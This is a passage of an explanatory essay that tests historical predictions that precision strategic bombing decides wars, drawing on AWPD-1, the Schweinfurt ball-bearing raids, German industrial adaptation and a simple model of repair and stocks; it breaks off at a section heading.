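# Have Past Predictions That Precision Technology Decides Wars Held Up?

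## What it means for precision strikes to decide a war

A precision-guided weapon is a bomb, missile or drone that corrects its course after release to hit a chosen point. Armed forces use these weapons against tanks and trenches, and against refineries, power stations, railways and headquarters far behind the front. Strategic attack means striking the economy, infrastructure or leadership that sustain a war. Since the 1920s, military planners have predicted that accurate strategic attack on a few vital targets would decide wars, first with bombers and optical bombsights, and later with laser-guided bombs. The current version of the prediction is about software that helps commanders pick targets, and about autonomous strikes, in which, for at least the last part of its flight, the weapon finds, selects or homes in on the target without a human steering it.

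The historian Bret Devereaux, in the *Collections* series on his blog ACOUP, sorts air power by what the attacker hopes to gain. Bombing enemy units to help win a battle is tactical, bombing bridges to slow an army is operational, and bombing meant by itself to change the enemy's policy or win the war is strategic. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-02, Strategic Attack* (2023) also defines strategic attack by purpose, and includes cyber operations as well as bombing. Under these definitions, two identical strikes on the same bridge can be different kinds of attack if their purposes differ. For comparing campaigns decades apart, it is simpler to sort strikes by target, separating those on the economy, infrastructure and leadership from those on forces in battle.

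### Hitting, cutting output, changing the outcome

People who say that a precision strike "worked" may mean that the weapon hit its target, that the hit reduced what the enemy's system produces (such as tonnes of crude oil refined per day), or that the lost output changed who won the war or when. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next.

In June 1943 American bombers struck a large synthetic rubber plant at Hüls, Germany, and closed it for a month. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, a team of civilian and military investigators, later examined the plant's records; its summary reports appear in *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (Air University Press, 1987). By the end of 1944, after much heavier raids on the oil plants that supplied the rubber works, German synthetic rubber production had fallen to about a sixth of its wartime peak. Yet the investigators found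 no indication that the rubber shortage had begun to limit the German army before the war ended.

In a commentary for the economics site VoxEU, the economic historian Mark Harrison distinguishes tactical success, when the attacker sinks the ships or destroys the factories, from strategic success, when the enemy's fighting power weakens as a result. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1962 that tactical success generally doesn't lead to strategic success because the defender adapts, making repairs, improving air defence and finding other ways to reduce the strikes' effect.

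Strikes can also affect a war's outcome without reducing output, because a country under attack moves guns, aircraft and crews away from the front to protect its factories. The U.S. Air Force faults the 1945 investigators for relying on production figures and so missing effects of this kind. The complaint is fair, but an attacker also uses aircraft and crews that could have gone elsewhere.

### Two senses of "decisive"

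Precision strikes are decisive alone if they end the war on the attacker's terms without a ground campaign or other major pressure. They are decisive in combination if they change who wins, or when, but need other pressure, such as a ground offensive or a blockade, to do so.

Much of the disagreement over air power comes from using "decisive" in two senses. The Survey concluded in 1945 that "Allied air power was decisive in the war in Western Europe", but it also recorded that Allied strategy had expected the advance of ground armies to decide the war. Major Simon Mace's article *Bombing to Win*, which takes its title from a book by the political scientist Robert Pape, quotes Pape's verdict: "No strategic bombing campaign has ever yielded decisive results." Under the definitions above, the Survey's verdict and Pape's can both be true, because the Survey was crediting air power as part of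 an invasion plan, while Pape was asking whether attacks on cities, industry or leaders had forced a government to concede.

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Pape credits precision-guided air power with "the decisive role" in forcing Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, mainly through strikes on Iraqi troops who also faced a ground army. Massing to stop the army made the troops easy to bomb, while scattering to escape the bombs made them easy to overrun. From 40 strategic air campaigns between the First World War and 1991, Pape concluded that concessions usually come from thwarting the enemy's military plan, and that strategic bombing is a marginal tool for getting them. Harrison reaches a compatible view in a discussion paper on economic warfare, finding that once one counts the enemy's adaptation, economic warfare and combat usually worked together and did not replace each other.

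The two senses can be hard to separate because the threat of invasion also puts pressure on an enemy. Pape argues that Serbia gave up Kosovo in 1999 mostly because it feared that NATO would send in ground troops. If he is right, bombing alone did not decide the war, even though NATO fought it entirely from the air. "Decisive in combination", by contrast, is too easy a standard to meet, since almost any large campaign contributes something to a victory. The claim only means much if its author says how the war would have gone without the strikes.

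### When a prediction is testable

A prediction about a weapon is testable if it includes a mechanism, a deadline and an outcome, as Giulio Douhet's did in 1928. Douhet, an Italian theorist of air power, predicted that 300 tons of bombs on civilian centres could end a war in a month because the population would force its government to make peace. Devereaux notes that German bombers dropped roughly 40,000 tons on London during the Blitz, about 133 times Douhet's figure. Britain fought on and its production rose, so Douhet was badly wrong.

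The U.S. Air Force states in its publication that strategic attack "can be the USAF's most decisive warfighting capability". Because the claim is only that it "can be", no campaign could refute it. In the same document, the service gives its planners a much better standard: objectives should be measurable and linked to the strikes by clear cause and effect. The mechanism of a forecast matters as much as its date. If a forecaster expects a fuel shortage to make a government surrender by a certain date, and it surrenders on time because its army has collapsed, the forecast was right about the date only by luck.

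### How a defender absorbs damage

Planners usually aim at a target system, a set of linked targets, such as all of a country's refineries, whose combined loss is supposed to produce the desired effect. What follows the strikes depends on a few things that the defender at least partly controls.

A cushion is the spare capacity, stocks and civilian consumption that absorb damage before the war effort suffers. Wartime Germany used nitrogen for both explosives and fertiliser. When bombing cut the supply in 1944, officials first planned to halve the farmers' share, which had been 54 percent of the total the year before, and then cancelled it. According to the Survey, this kept munitions plants supplied until about the end of the year. Then the cushion was nearly gone, explosives production fell, and the Germans were filling shells partly with rock salt.

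Repair time is the average time from a damaging hit until the lost capacity works again. Hüls is a useful case because it recovered gradually, reaching 72 percent of capacity in three months and full production in seven. If output rose steadily between those points, the plant lost a little under three months of full production to the raid.

Substitution means meeting the same need another way, with other plants, materials or suppliers, or with some users going without. Before the Second World War, Britain imported more than three-quarters of its wheat and flour, fats and sugar. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half their rate in the early months of the war, but, as Harrison recounts for VoxEU, calories per person barely changed. Farms grew more, and the government rationed meats and other luxuries but not bread or potatoes. Olson concluded from this that no good is essential in all its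 uses, so the damage depends on how many inessential uses the defender can give up. Rich economies have many such uses. Olson also thought substitution had limits, and that Germany reached them with oil in 1944.

Dispersal spreads production over many small sites so that no single raid can stop it. German officials dispersed aircraft manufacture in 1944, and output rose. Dispersal later became a weakness because the scattered workshops depended on railways that the Allies were also bombing.

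Re-attack means hitting a target again, before or after the defender has repaired it. A raid on 12 May 1944 stopped production at Leuna, the largest German synthetic oil plant. The plant was partly running again in about ten days, but it stopped again when the bombers returned on 28 May. The Survey concluded that no single attack had put an indispensable industry permanently out of action.

### A small model

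The numbers that follow are illustrative. They describe no real country, but they show how these pieces fit together.

Offline capacity is plant that cannot run because of damage. If hits arrive at a steady rate, then

offline capacity = capacity knocked out per day × average repair time.

Suppose a system has 100 identical units, of which users need 80. The attacker knocks out one unit a day, and each takes 20 days to repair. The number of broken units climbs for 20 days, then stays at 20 because one unit is repaired each day as another is knocked out. The remaining 80 units are just enough, so output does not fall. In this model, the attacker could continue at that rate for ten years without costing the defender anything except repair bills.

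If the attacker doubles the rate to two units a day and repair time stays the same, 40 units are offline and output falls from 80 to 60, a loss of a quarter. The defender can reverse that loss by halving the repair time to ten days, which cuts offline capacity back to 20 and returns output to 80.

| Units lost per day | Repair time (days) | Units offline | Units working | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
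| 1 | 20 | 20 | 80 | none |
| 1.5 | 20 | 30 | 70 | one-eighth |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 60 | one-quarter |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 80 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 40 | one-half |

Stocks delay the shortage further. Suppose the defender has stored 2,400 units of product, enough to meet 30 days' need. That would cover a shortfall of 20 units a day for 120 days. Because the damage also takes time to build up, users in the two-a-day case notice nothing until around day 135, and then lose a quarter of their supply more or less at once.

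So a campaign's effect can stay near zero for months and then appear suddenly. Russian oil refining has roughly followed this pattern. When Ukrainian strikes took 20 percent of Russia's refining capacity offline in the autumn of 2025, output fell only 3 to 6 percent, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine's Strikes Take 20% of Russia's Oil Refining Offline*. A year later, the volume refined fell 45 percent in about three weeks, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone attacks have cut the amount of oil Russia refines* (2026). Harrison and Voth describe a slower version in wartime Germany, where civilians absorbed the losses and war production began to decline only when the regime could get no further sacrifices out of them.

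The U.S. Air Force tells its planners to expect hidden effects that build up until a system fails, and cautions them against giving up early. The advice is sound, but it can also be used to excuse any failing campaign. On day 100 of the model, supply to users is the same whether a campaign is about to reduce it or never will. Hits per day, repair times and stock levels distinguish the two cases, because they can be used to estimate when supply will fall, if ever.

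In the model, greater accuracy raises the rate of loss for a given effort. If one drone in twenty disables a unit, the attacker needs 40 drones a day to disable two units; if one in ten does, it needs 20. Accuracy doesn't reduce the defender's spare capacity or stored fuel, but it may lengthen repairs if the attacker can pick out the components that are hardest to replace. The energy analyst Sergey Vakulenko, who calls Russia's petrol supply a race between drones and repair teams, reports this happening where refineries need imported parts (*Russian Oil Sector Battered but Not Broken by Ukrainian Air Attacks*, 2026).

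### Where the model breaks

Hits arrive unevenly. Suppose the attacker knocks out 40 units in one night and then does nothing for 39 days. The average is still one a day, which is harmless according to the table, but output is down by a quarter for 20 days. A defender could get through this only with stocks, which it could refill in the 20 quiet days that followed.

Some plants also matter more than others because other plants depend on them. The largest German synthetic rubber plant, at Schkopau, relied on hydrogen from the Leuna oil plant, so bombing Leuna stopped production at Schkopau even though Schkopau had not been hit. Such links make a system more fragile than one would expect from the number of plants.

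These sums also hold only if the attacker never strikes a unit that is already offline. If the attacker chose among the 100 units at random, two strikes a day would keep only about 29 offline, rather than the 40 the simple formula gives, and the shortfall would shrink from 20 units a day to 9. If every repeat hit made the repair crews start over, about 33 units would be offline and the shortfall would be 13. This is a practical worry. In 1991, by the U.S. Air Force's own account, the coalition against Iraq had made almost no plans for assessing damage, and its aircraft kept striking some electrical and weapons-storage targets long after precise hits had destroyed them.

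The 80 is the least reliable number in the model, which treats an economy's needs as fixed. Olson criticised wartime target selection for the same assumption. A government can lower the 80 by rationing fuel and shorten the 20 days by sending labourers to repair the refineries. Germany put as many as 350,000 men to work repairing, rebuilding and dispersing its oil plants.

Calculations of lost output can't show whether a shortage will lead to defeat. That also depends on the army's own stores, how long missing fuel or shells take to matter in battle, and whether the government is willing to fight on regardless. By early 1945 bombing had brought the German war economy close to collapse, and the Survey judged that the armies could not have kept fighting effectively for more than a few months. Allied troops overran them before the full effects reached the front.

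## 1921 to 1941: the prediction that bombing key targets would win

Douhet gave his figure of 300 tons seven years after publishing the theory behind it in *The Command of the Air* (1921). He wanted an independent force of bombers, accompanied by heavily armed "battle planes" to fight off defenders. It would destroy the enemy's aircraft factories and airfields, and bomb cities until their inhabitants lost the will to go on. His theory needed little accuracy because it relied on fear, and cities are very large targets. British forecasters also feared bombing and, Harrison notes, projected that German raids would kill 600,000 people in the first two months of a war.

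The prediction appealed to people partly because of how some explained Germany's defeat in 1918. The British military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued that Germany surrendered because its civilians had lost the will to fight, even though its armies were still powerful and its borders intact. Brigadier General William "Billy" Mitchell, the most outspoken American advocate of air power, put less weight on morale. In 1926 he told a committee of the House of Representatives that armies had only ever shielded a country's "vital centers", which aircraft could now reach directly. He counted production, population, farming and communications as vital centers, which covers almost everything in a country.

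### The industrial web

Instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School, where the US Army taught its airmen how to use aircraft in war, spent the 1930s trying to narrow the list of targets. Haywood Hansell, one of the instructors, recalls in *Integrating Strategy, Air Doctrines, and War Plans* that they concluded that modern states depend on a few national systems, such as electricity and railways, and that accurately bombing the critical points in those systems would paralyse both war production and civilian life. This is usually called industrial web theory, because a break in one strand is supposed to shake the whole web.

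*Warden and the Air Corps Tactical School* (West, 1999) compares the theory with the American plan for bombing Iraq in 1991 and quotes the school's lectures at length. In 1939 Major Muir Fairchild taught that a modern economy as a whole depends on "each one of its individual elements". Taken literally, this means that every part is essential and no part could be replaced by another.

The school disagreed with Douhet about bombing people. Its instructors thought it immoral. They also thought it wasteful, because people can scatter or take shelter and the effect on them wears off. Attacking cities was a last resort, and even then the aim was to make them uninhabitable. From a study of New York, the instructors concluded that very few hits on water conduits, pumping stations, railway lines, bridges and harbour terminals could disable the systems the city needed to survive.

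They used New York because the War Department had forbidden them to study foreign countries. So they analysed the American economy and assumed that other industrial states worked similarly. They ranked industries and services by how many activities used each one, with electric power first, followed by transport, fuel, food and steel. Studying an economy at peace could not show how easily a country at war would manage with less.

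The school's only evidence from war came from 1914–18. Major Harold George told the class of 1936 that they were not concerned with fighting the past war. Venable, in *The Strategic Triangle*, interprets this as dismissing much of the value of studying it. But Fairchild did draw on that war, pointing out that merely speeding up American industry had caused shortages, congested transport and weakened morale. He also called blockade the main weapon of the conflict.

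Advocates of naval blockade had made the same assumption about fragile economies a generation earlier. The banker Ivan Bloch argued in 1899 that interrupting trade would bring famine to the industrial countries of Western Europe and end any war. Some British naval thinkers expected a blockade to defeat Germany. According to Harrison, they all imagined a shock spreading along complex supply chains until the whole economy failed. Instead, economies adapted to years of blockade. German cities did go hungry, and many authorities credited the blockade with winning or shortening the war. But the case Fairchild relied on is doubtful, because Germany had also made enemies of its main food suppliers and taken resources away from its own farms. Harrison argues that these decisions may have mattered more than the blockade.

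### What the bombsight was supposed to do

Unlike Douhet's theory, the industrial web theory required bombs to hit particular buildings. A bomb dropped from 20,000 feet falls for more than half a minute. Because it keeps the aircraft's forward speed, a bomb released at 200 miles an hour travels about two miles forward as it falls, so the crew must release it that far short of the target. Misjudging the aircraft's speed over the ground by five miles an hour moves the impact by some 250 feet.

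Carl Norden, an engineer working for the US Navy, designed a sight that did this calculation mechanically. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Norden M-9 Bombsight* page, the bombardier entered wind, airspeed and altitude, then kept the target in view while the sight calculated when to release the bombs. When linked to an autopilot, the sight also let the bombardier steer the aircraft on its final approach.

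The Navy received two prototypes of the Norden bombsight at its proving ground in Dahlgren, Virginia, in February 1931. According to NAVSEA, the Navy's engineering command, staff there bench-tested the components and then flew them. The Air Corps acquired its first Norden sight in 1932. According to *The Bombsight War*, its gyroscope could tumble in rough air and spoil the bombing run. Levelling it by hand also took precious time. The sight was still much better than anything else available.

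Claims about bombing accuracy went beyond what tests showed. In 1940 the president of Norden's company said that a 15-foot square was not "a very difficult target to hit" from 30,000 feet. In everyday practice that year, Air Corps bombardiers missed by an average of 400 feet (Correll, 2008, *Daylight Precision Bombing*). Accuracy was far worse in combat, when crews were under fire.

### Five premises

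Put together, the American prediction rests on five premises:

1. Bombers will get through the defences.
2. Their bombs will hit the targets.
3. An economy has a few points on which the rest depends.
4. The enemy cannot make good the damage in time.
5. Economic collapse ends resistance.

Bombing could decide a war by itself in this way only if all five claims were true. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, there would be about a one in three chance that all were true.

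The belief that bombers would get through was reasonable when the school adopted it. In 1932 bombers were about as fast as fighters, and defenders had no radar to locate attackers. Captain Claire Chennault, who taught fighter tactics at the school until 1936, argued instead that good interceptors guided by ground observers could defeat an air attack. Phillip Meilinger, a retired Air Force pilot and historian, writes in *The Prescient Planners of AWPD-1* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2011) that Chennault's colleagues ignored his warning and that planners did not revise the assumption once radar arrived.

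Repair got the least attention. None of the five principles that Hansell lists as the basis of the school's doctrine concerns it. The school's lecturers said elsewhere that "it would seem obvious" that any air force worthy of the name could destroy things faster than the enemy replaced them, but the school gave no figures for either rate.

McMullen (2001), in *The United States Strategic Bombing Survey and Air Force Doctrine*, finds that the instructors thought defeating the enemy's army would bring victory but was unnecessary, because the real object was the will of the people at home. They expected economic damage both to deprive the army of supplies and to make civilians give up. Only the second effect depends on civilians changing their government's mind, since an army without fuel has to stop whatever people at home think.

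### AWPD-1 as a dated forecast

In July 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt asked how much the United States would have to produce to defeat its potential enemies. Hansell, George and two other former instructors, Kenneth Walker and Laurence Kuter, wrote the air force's answer in little more than a week that August. It became known as AWPD-1, after the Air War Plans Division, where they worked. The text, transcribed online as *Victory Plan (Part B)* (2009), quantifies the school's theory.

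| Target system in Germany | Targets | Effect the planners expected | Bomber groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 50 | Loss of 40 percent of generating capacity | 32 |
| Railways and canals | 47 | Breakdown of the transport system | 30 |
| Synthetic oil plants | 27 | Loss of nearly half the petroleum supply | 17 |
| Aircraft assembly, aluminium and magnesium | 30 | Weakening of the German air force | 19 |
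| Total | 154 | | 98 |

The planners wrote that losing this much electricity while oil and transport were also under attack would "in all probability" cause Germany's military and civil establishment to collapse. They expected six months of bombing at full strength to destroy all the targets. According to Meilinger, the bombing was to start on a small scale in April 1942, become a full offensive in April 1944 and finish by September 1944. Hansell puts the end of the six months about two years after the outbreak of war, which would be December 1943 if counted from Pearl Harbor. September 1944 is the better date for judging the prediction, because the planners assumed that the weather over Germany would allow continuous bombing only in the six summer months.

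This forecast is far better than most because it gives a mechanism, a deadline and an outcome, but it has two loopholes. First, the planners said only that a land invasion "may not be necessary" if the bombing succeeded, and they provided aircraft to support one in case it didn't. Second, Hansell says the key element of the plan was that the whole bomber force should attack only these targets for the full six months. Commanders in a real war were always likely to divert some of the bombers, so a defender of the theory could always say that nobody had tried it properly.

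### How the planners sized the force

They began with practice bombing from June to December 1940. At 20,000 feet, half the bombs fell within 220 feet of the aiming point along the line of flight, and half within 275 feet across it. A single bomb therefore had a 1.2 percent chance of hitting a target 100 feet square. They decided that it would take 220 bombers to be 90 percent sure of at least one hit, counting each bomber as one bomb because its whole load would tend to land together. (At 1.2 percent, 191 would be enough.) By the same error figures, about one bomb in 3,700 dropped from 20,000 feet would land in a 15-foot square, which Norden's company president thought was easy to hit from 30,000 feet.

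British crews had missed by about 2.25 times as much in combat as on the practice range, so the planners multiplied the American errors by 2.25. Because bombs scatter in two dimensions, the number needed rises with the square of the error, in this case roughly fivefold. That meant about 1,080 bomber sorties for each target, or 30 missions by a group sending 36 aircraft. Hitting 154 targets in six months, with each group flying eight missions a month, would take 98 groups, or 6,860 bombers.

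The planners' calculations were reasonably cautious. British experts thought that about 17 hits would destroy a typical power station measuring 500 by 300 feet. If the planners had estimated wartime bombing errors correctly, 1,080 bombs would score about 37 hits. But the result was very sensitive to accuracy. If they had expected errors 4.5 times as large as in practice bombing, they would have needed nearly 400 bomber groups.

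The request was already enormous for an Army that had received 61 four-engine bombers in 1940. The full plan called for more than 60,000 aircraft, over half of them trainers, and more than two million people. Britain and the Middle East had airfields for only 54 of the 98 groups, so the other 44 were to fly a bomber with a radius of 4,000 miles that did not yet exist. Until it arrived, the 54 groups would fly twice as often, with two crews per aircraft.

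### What the planners knew

The planners knew a good deal about the buildings they were targeting. Hansell's intelligence staff got drawings of Germany's power plants from American banks that had lent much of the money for the power system. An oil specialist on the staff had worked in Germany and in the Romanian oilfields. The Royal Air Force gave Hansell nearly a ton of material, mostly folders on individual targets.

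The planners admitted to having "only a smattering of facts" about bombing in war. Their factor of 2.25 came from 15 British attacks on a single target. They also knew that German fighters had intercepted B-17s, the heavy bombers they were relying on, and that British fighters had driven the Germans out of daylight bombing in 1940. They conceded that nobody had yet shown that better guns and armour would overcome fighters, and they recommended building 13 experimental escort aircraft, but they still judged deep daylight raids feasible.

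The planners knew least about how Germany would adapt. They did consider this for transport, arguing that railways already at capacity could not take over the quarter of freight that went by canal. They also expected attacks on aircraft factories to take time to have an effect, because Germany held large reserves of aircraft. But they did not know how much oil Germany had stored before the war, and they did not calculate how it could adapt to losing electricity. By their own figures, industry used 80 percent of the power. If the government had cut off every other user, a 40 percent loss of capacity would have reduced industry's supply by at most a quarter, and civilian industries could have absorbed much of that loss.

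The planners assumed that once they had destroyed a target, "an occasional attack in much smaller force" would keep it out of use. Hansell remembers repeat attacks as part of the calculation, but the planners allotted no sorties for them. They assigned a railway yard the same 30 missions as a power station, although they noted that crews could repair damaged track fairly easily and that bombers would have to keep going back.

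A year later a new American plan, *Requirements for Air Ascendancy*, listed 177 targets in a suggested order of attack. Aircraft and engine factories and submarine yards now came first, ahead of transport, electric power and oil. German fighters and submarines were urgent threats by then, but such a large change in one year also suggests that the planners were unsure which targets the German economy depended on. Neither list included ball bearings, which American bombers attacked in 1943 in the hope of crippling German industry.

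## 1943 and early 1944: attacks on German ball-bearing and aircraft plants

A small group of economists in London got ball bearings onto the American target list. Colonel Richard Hughes, chief planner for the US air forces in Europe, thought it was wrong that he depended entirely on British intelligence, so he had civilians sent over from Washington. The first arrived in September 1942, and the group became known as the Economic (or Enemy) Objectives Unit. One member was Walt Rostow, later President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser.

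Hughes first had them study single factories. For each one, they toured a British factory that did the same work, then worked out which buildings mattered most and how fast production would recover from a raid. According to Rostow's *The Beginnings of Air Targeting*, British intelligence officers saw this interest in particular buildings as a sign of undue optimism and even "faint morbidity".

### Stocks and flows

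The air force also asked the economists which industries the whole German economy depended on, which was the Tactical School's old question. The economists preferred to ask how much, how soon and for how long a set of raids would weaken German forces at the front, and what the air force would expend on them.

In a March 1943 report, the economists treated the weapons in service as a stock that grows through production and repair and shrinks through losses. An attacker can reduce production and repair or increase losses, and the better choice depends on how quickly weapons are lost and replaced. Each month Germany built new combat aircraft equal to more than a quarter of its front-line strength, so the economists recommended bombing aircraft production. Submarines lasted much longer, so sinking them seemed likely to achieve more than bombing the yards that built them.

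| Weapon | Front-line strength | Built per month | Lost per month | Turnover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 2,000 | 650 | 650 | 3 months |
| Bombers | 2,400 | 550 | 550 | 4 months |
| Tanks | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 months |
| Submarines | 300 | 22 | 6 | 50 months |
| Army trucks | 400,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 50 months |

Turnover time is a force's strength divided by its monthly losses, or how long the force would last without replacements. If fighter production stopped and losses continued at 650 a month, Germany would lose half its fighters in about seven weeks. But stopping bearing production would not stop fighter production at once, because factories had stocks of bearings and half-built aircraft. The economists therefore estimated that fighter strength would take "fully 5 months" to halve and tank strength nine months, and they called the assumptions behind these figures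 optimistic.

Both estimates imply that factories could keep running for three and a half to four months without new bearings. The bombers would have had to end bearing production by about August 1943 to halve the number of German tanks by the spring of 1944, when the Allies planned to invade France.

The unit compared bearings with oil, rubber, copper, steel, grinding wheels and several other industries. Oil and transport had hundreds of targets, far too many for the bombers available in 1943, whereas a few factories made the bearings that most weapons needed. Rostow says the planners expected Germany to protect its fighter production from any shortage of bearings, and hoped the attacks would reduce its output of other weapons.

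In April 1943 Major General Ira Eaker, who commanded the US Eighth Air Force in England, submitted its *Plan for the Build-up and Employment of the Bomber Offensive* (1943), which lists 76 targets in six industries. Eaker's planners expected to eliminate 76 percent of German bearing production, with "immediate and critical repercussions" on the production of tanks, aircraft and artillery. The bombing was meant to prepare for an invasion, so Eaker predicted it would be decisive only in combination with a ground campaign.

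### The raids on Schweinfurt

The Bavarian town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's bearings by the Survey's count, and nearly two-thirds according to *The Cost of Schweinfurt* (Correll, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010). On 17 August 1943 the Eighth Air Force sent 230 B-17s there and 146 to the Messerschmitt fighter factory at Regensburg. The Regensburg force was meant to arrive at almost the same time and draw off the German fighters. But fog kept the Schweinfurt bombers on the ground for about five hours, so the German pilots had time to land, refuel and attack the Schweinfurt force too. The American escort fighters had to turn back near the German border.

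The two forces lost 60 bombers and 601 men. The bombers' gunners claimed to have shot down 288 German fighters, but the Germans lost between 25 and 35.

| Raid on Schweinfurt | Bombers sent | Bombers lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 August 1943 | 230 | 36 | 16% |
| 14 October 1943 | 291 | 60 | 21% |
| 24 February 1944 | 238 | 11 | 5% |

Sources differ by a plane or two on the first two loss figures. At October's loss rate, a crew would have had about one chance in 300 of surviving a 25-mission tour. The Eighth Air Force stopped flying deep into Germany without escorts and did not return to Schweinfurt for four months. By February 1944 it had fighters that could escort the bombers all the way to their targets.

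### How accurate precision bombing was

Most bombs missed, even when the bombers got through. The Survey, in the summary report reprinted by Air University Press, found that only about 20 percent of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. That share peaked at 70 percent in February 1945. A circle with a 1,000-foot radius covers 72 acres, so even a bomb that landed inside it could easily miss the factory.

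Cloud, smoke and anti-aircraft fire made aiming harder. The bombers also had to fly in tight formations to defend themselves, and a formation's bombs fell in a pattern wider than most factories. Rostow conceded that what the Americans called precision bombing "was, in fact, pattern bombing".

If the bombs scattered around the aiming point in a bell curve, putting 20 percent of them within 1,000 feet means that errors were about four times as large as in the practice bombing of 1940. AWPD-1 had allowed for errors 2.25 times as large. By its own method, it should have called for more than 300 bomber groups rather than 98. Part of the gap comes from the weather, because the plan assumed clear summer skies. On 11 January 1944, two groups bombing Brunswick put more than 70 percent of their bombs within 1,000 feet of the aiming point.

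### How Germany got by without the bearings

In September 1943 Schweinfurt's bearing output was 65 percent below its level before the August raid, according to industry records that the Survey examined. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, remembered a fall of 38 percent after that raid and 67 percent after the October raid. If Schweinfurt made half of Germany's bearings and output at the other plants held steady, the industry figure implies that Germany lost about a third of its bearing production that September.

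Stocks covered the shortfall in bearings at first. Speer recalled that they were enough for six to eight weeks. If he meant weeks of normal use, they could have made up a one-third shortfall for four to six months. But supplies were tighter, perhaps because the stocks did not include every size. Factories sent men with knapsacks to collect whatever bearings were ready that day.

German engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing. Many machines had ball bearings where a plain bearing, in which the shaft turns inside a smooth sleeve, would do. Plants that the Allies had not bombed raised their output.

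The raids also did less lasting damage than the photographs of ruined factories suggested, because most of the machine tools survived. The heaviest bombs dropped in August weighed 1,000 pounds and made up fewer than a third of the total. Hansell argues in the chapter published online as ibiblio's *Execution and Evaluation* that the bombers should have carried 2,000-pound bombs with longer fuse delays, to reach the heavy machines on the ground floor. As Speer explains in EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022), a factory that machines metal can restart with whatever tools still work and then add more. A chemical plant can make nothing until workers have restored at least one complete production line.

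Dispersal took longer because Speer could not move the industry immediately without stopping production when bearings were scarcest. The government appointed an official with unlimited priority for men and materials, who spread production over more sites. Despite further attacks, output had returned to its pre-raid level by autumn 1944. The Survey found no evidence that the campaign, which used about 12,000 tons of bombs, had "any measurable effect on essential war production".

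### The aircraft factories

The economists also had doubts about aircraft factories as targets. They expected damage to airframe plants, which build and assemble fuselages and wings, to be short-lived because these plants contained few specialised machines. Engine plants looked more vulnerable, but many were around Berlin, which the bombers could not expect to reach before late 1943, so the bombers attacked airframe plants instead.

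The attacks seemed to work at first. The German air force accepted 1,050 new fighters of its two main single-engine types in July 1943 and only 560 in December. Part of this drop occurred because the Germans chose to disperse production, which disrupted it. Bad weather also delayed acceptance flights, so some aircraft built in late 1943 probably appear in the figures for early 1944.

The heaviest attack came during Big Week, from 20 to 25 February 1944. American bombers flew 3,800 sorties and dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on aircraft plants. The Survey found that the raids on the industry had damaged 75 percent of the buildings at plants making 90 percent of German aircraft. Yet Germany accepted more aircraft from its factories in March than in January, and the number kept rising. Fighter acceptances peaked at 3,375 in September.

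The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) attributes much of the rise in German aircraft production to plans that German officials had made six to nine months earlier. The industry also had about twice the plant and equipment it was using, because most factories had been working a single shift. Speer's ministry took over production from the air force and set up a Fighter Staff, which brought idle machines into use, reduced the number of aircraft types and split production into small units. It also relied on slave labour. Allied intelligence lost track of the dispersed plants and estimated German production for 1944 at 22,440 aircraft, while the true figure was 39,807.

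The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, a director of the Survey, wrote in Outlook India that the attacks on ball-bearing and aircraft plants were "sadly useless". Rising output does not show that the attacks were useless, because Germany might have built even more without them. The Survey's aircraft investigators estimated that bombing reduced German production by about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, when Germany built 53,000. They attributed roughly half the reduction to damage and half to the inefficiency of dispersed production. Their estimate is shaky because it compares actual output with what the factories could have made. The investigators were also unsure whether Germany would have had the fuel and pilots to use the extra aircraft.

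### How the German fighter force was beaten

Eaker's planners wanted to bomb the factories because, they wrote in 1943, "we cannot hope to reduce German fighter strength by mere attrition". German fighter production grew despite the bombing, but the fighter force still collapsed in the spring of 1944 because the Allies increased its losses.

Extra fuel tanks that pilots could drop in flight gave American fighters more range, and the long-range P-51 Mustang joined them from December 1943. Early in 1944 commanders also ordered the escorts to seek out and pursue German fighters instead of staying close to the bombers. The Americans claimed more than 1,100 German fighters in each of the first three months of 1944. These claims were probably far too high, as those of August 1943 had been, but Germany was also losing experienced pilots, and building more aircraft could not make up for that.

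The factory raids still contributed, because German pilots had to defend the factories. Lieutenant General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic bombers, later opposed switching them to French railway yards, partly because he thought German fighters would not defend the yards. The Americans lost 226 bombers and 28 escort fighters during Big Week. When the Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June, the German air force had 80 operational aircraft in France.

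The campaign against aircraft plants helped decide the war in combination with an invasion, but not in the way its planners had predicted. A forecaster who looked only at the outcome might have wrongly concluded that bombing factories stops production.

### Essential goods and essential uses

Olson's criticism of wartime target selection grew partly out of the ball-bearing campaign. As Harrison explains for VoxEU, he was objecting to input-output models, which the economist Wassily Leontief had developed. These models describe how much of each material every industry uses, and they assume fixed proportions. If every weapon needs a set amount of each input, then

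weapons built = the smallest of (bearings ÷ bearings per weapon), (steel ÷ steel per weapon), and so on.

In a model that allows no substitutes for any input, every input looks essential. Whenever bearings are the scarcest input in such a model, losing a further third of them cuts weapons production by a third.

Olson's distinction between essential and inessential uses gives a different result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that arms factories use 100 bearings a day, but only 40 go where nothing else will work. With fixed proportions, losing 35 bearings a day cuts weapons output by 35 percent. If engineers can replace the other 60, the same loss does not reduce output at all. Output starts to fall only when the factories lose more than 60 bearings a day, and then it falls quickly, reaching half its original level when 20 are left.

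Substitution uses resources, since engineers must redesign machines and workers must leave other jobs to rebuild plants. Olson argued that Germany could take these resources from less important activities.

The criticism applies more to the choice of bearings than to the economists' theory. The Objectives Unit allowed for stocks and for civilian consumption that the Germans could divert to war. It also had figures from the British Ministry of Supply on how many bearings went to various military and civilian uses. But it could not tell from these figures how many bearings engineers could do without, and it seems to have badly underestimated that number.

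### Would prompt re-attack have worked?

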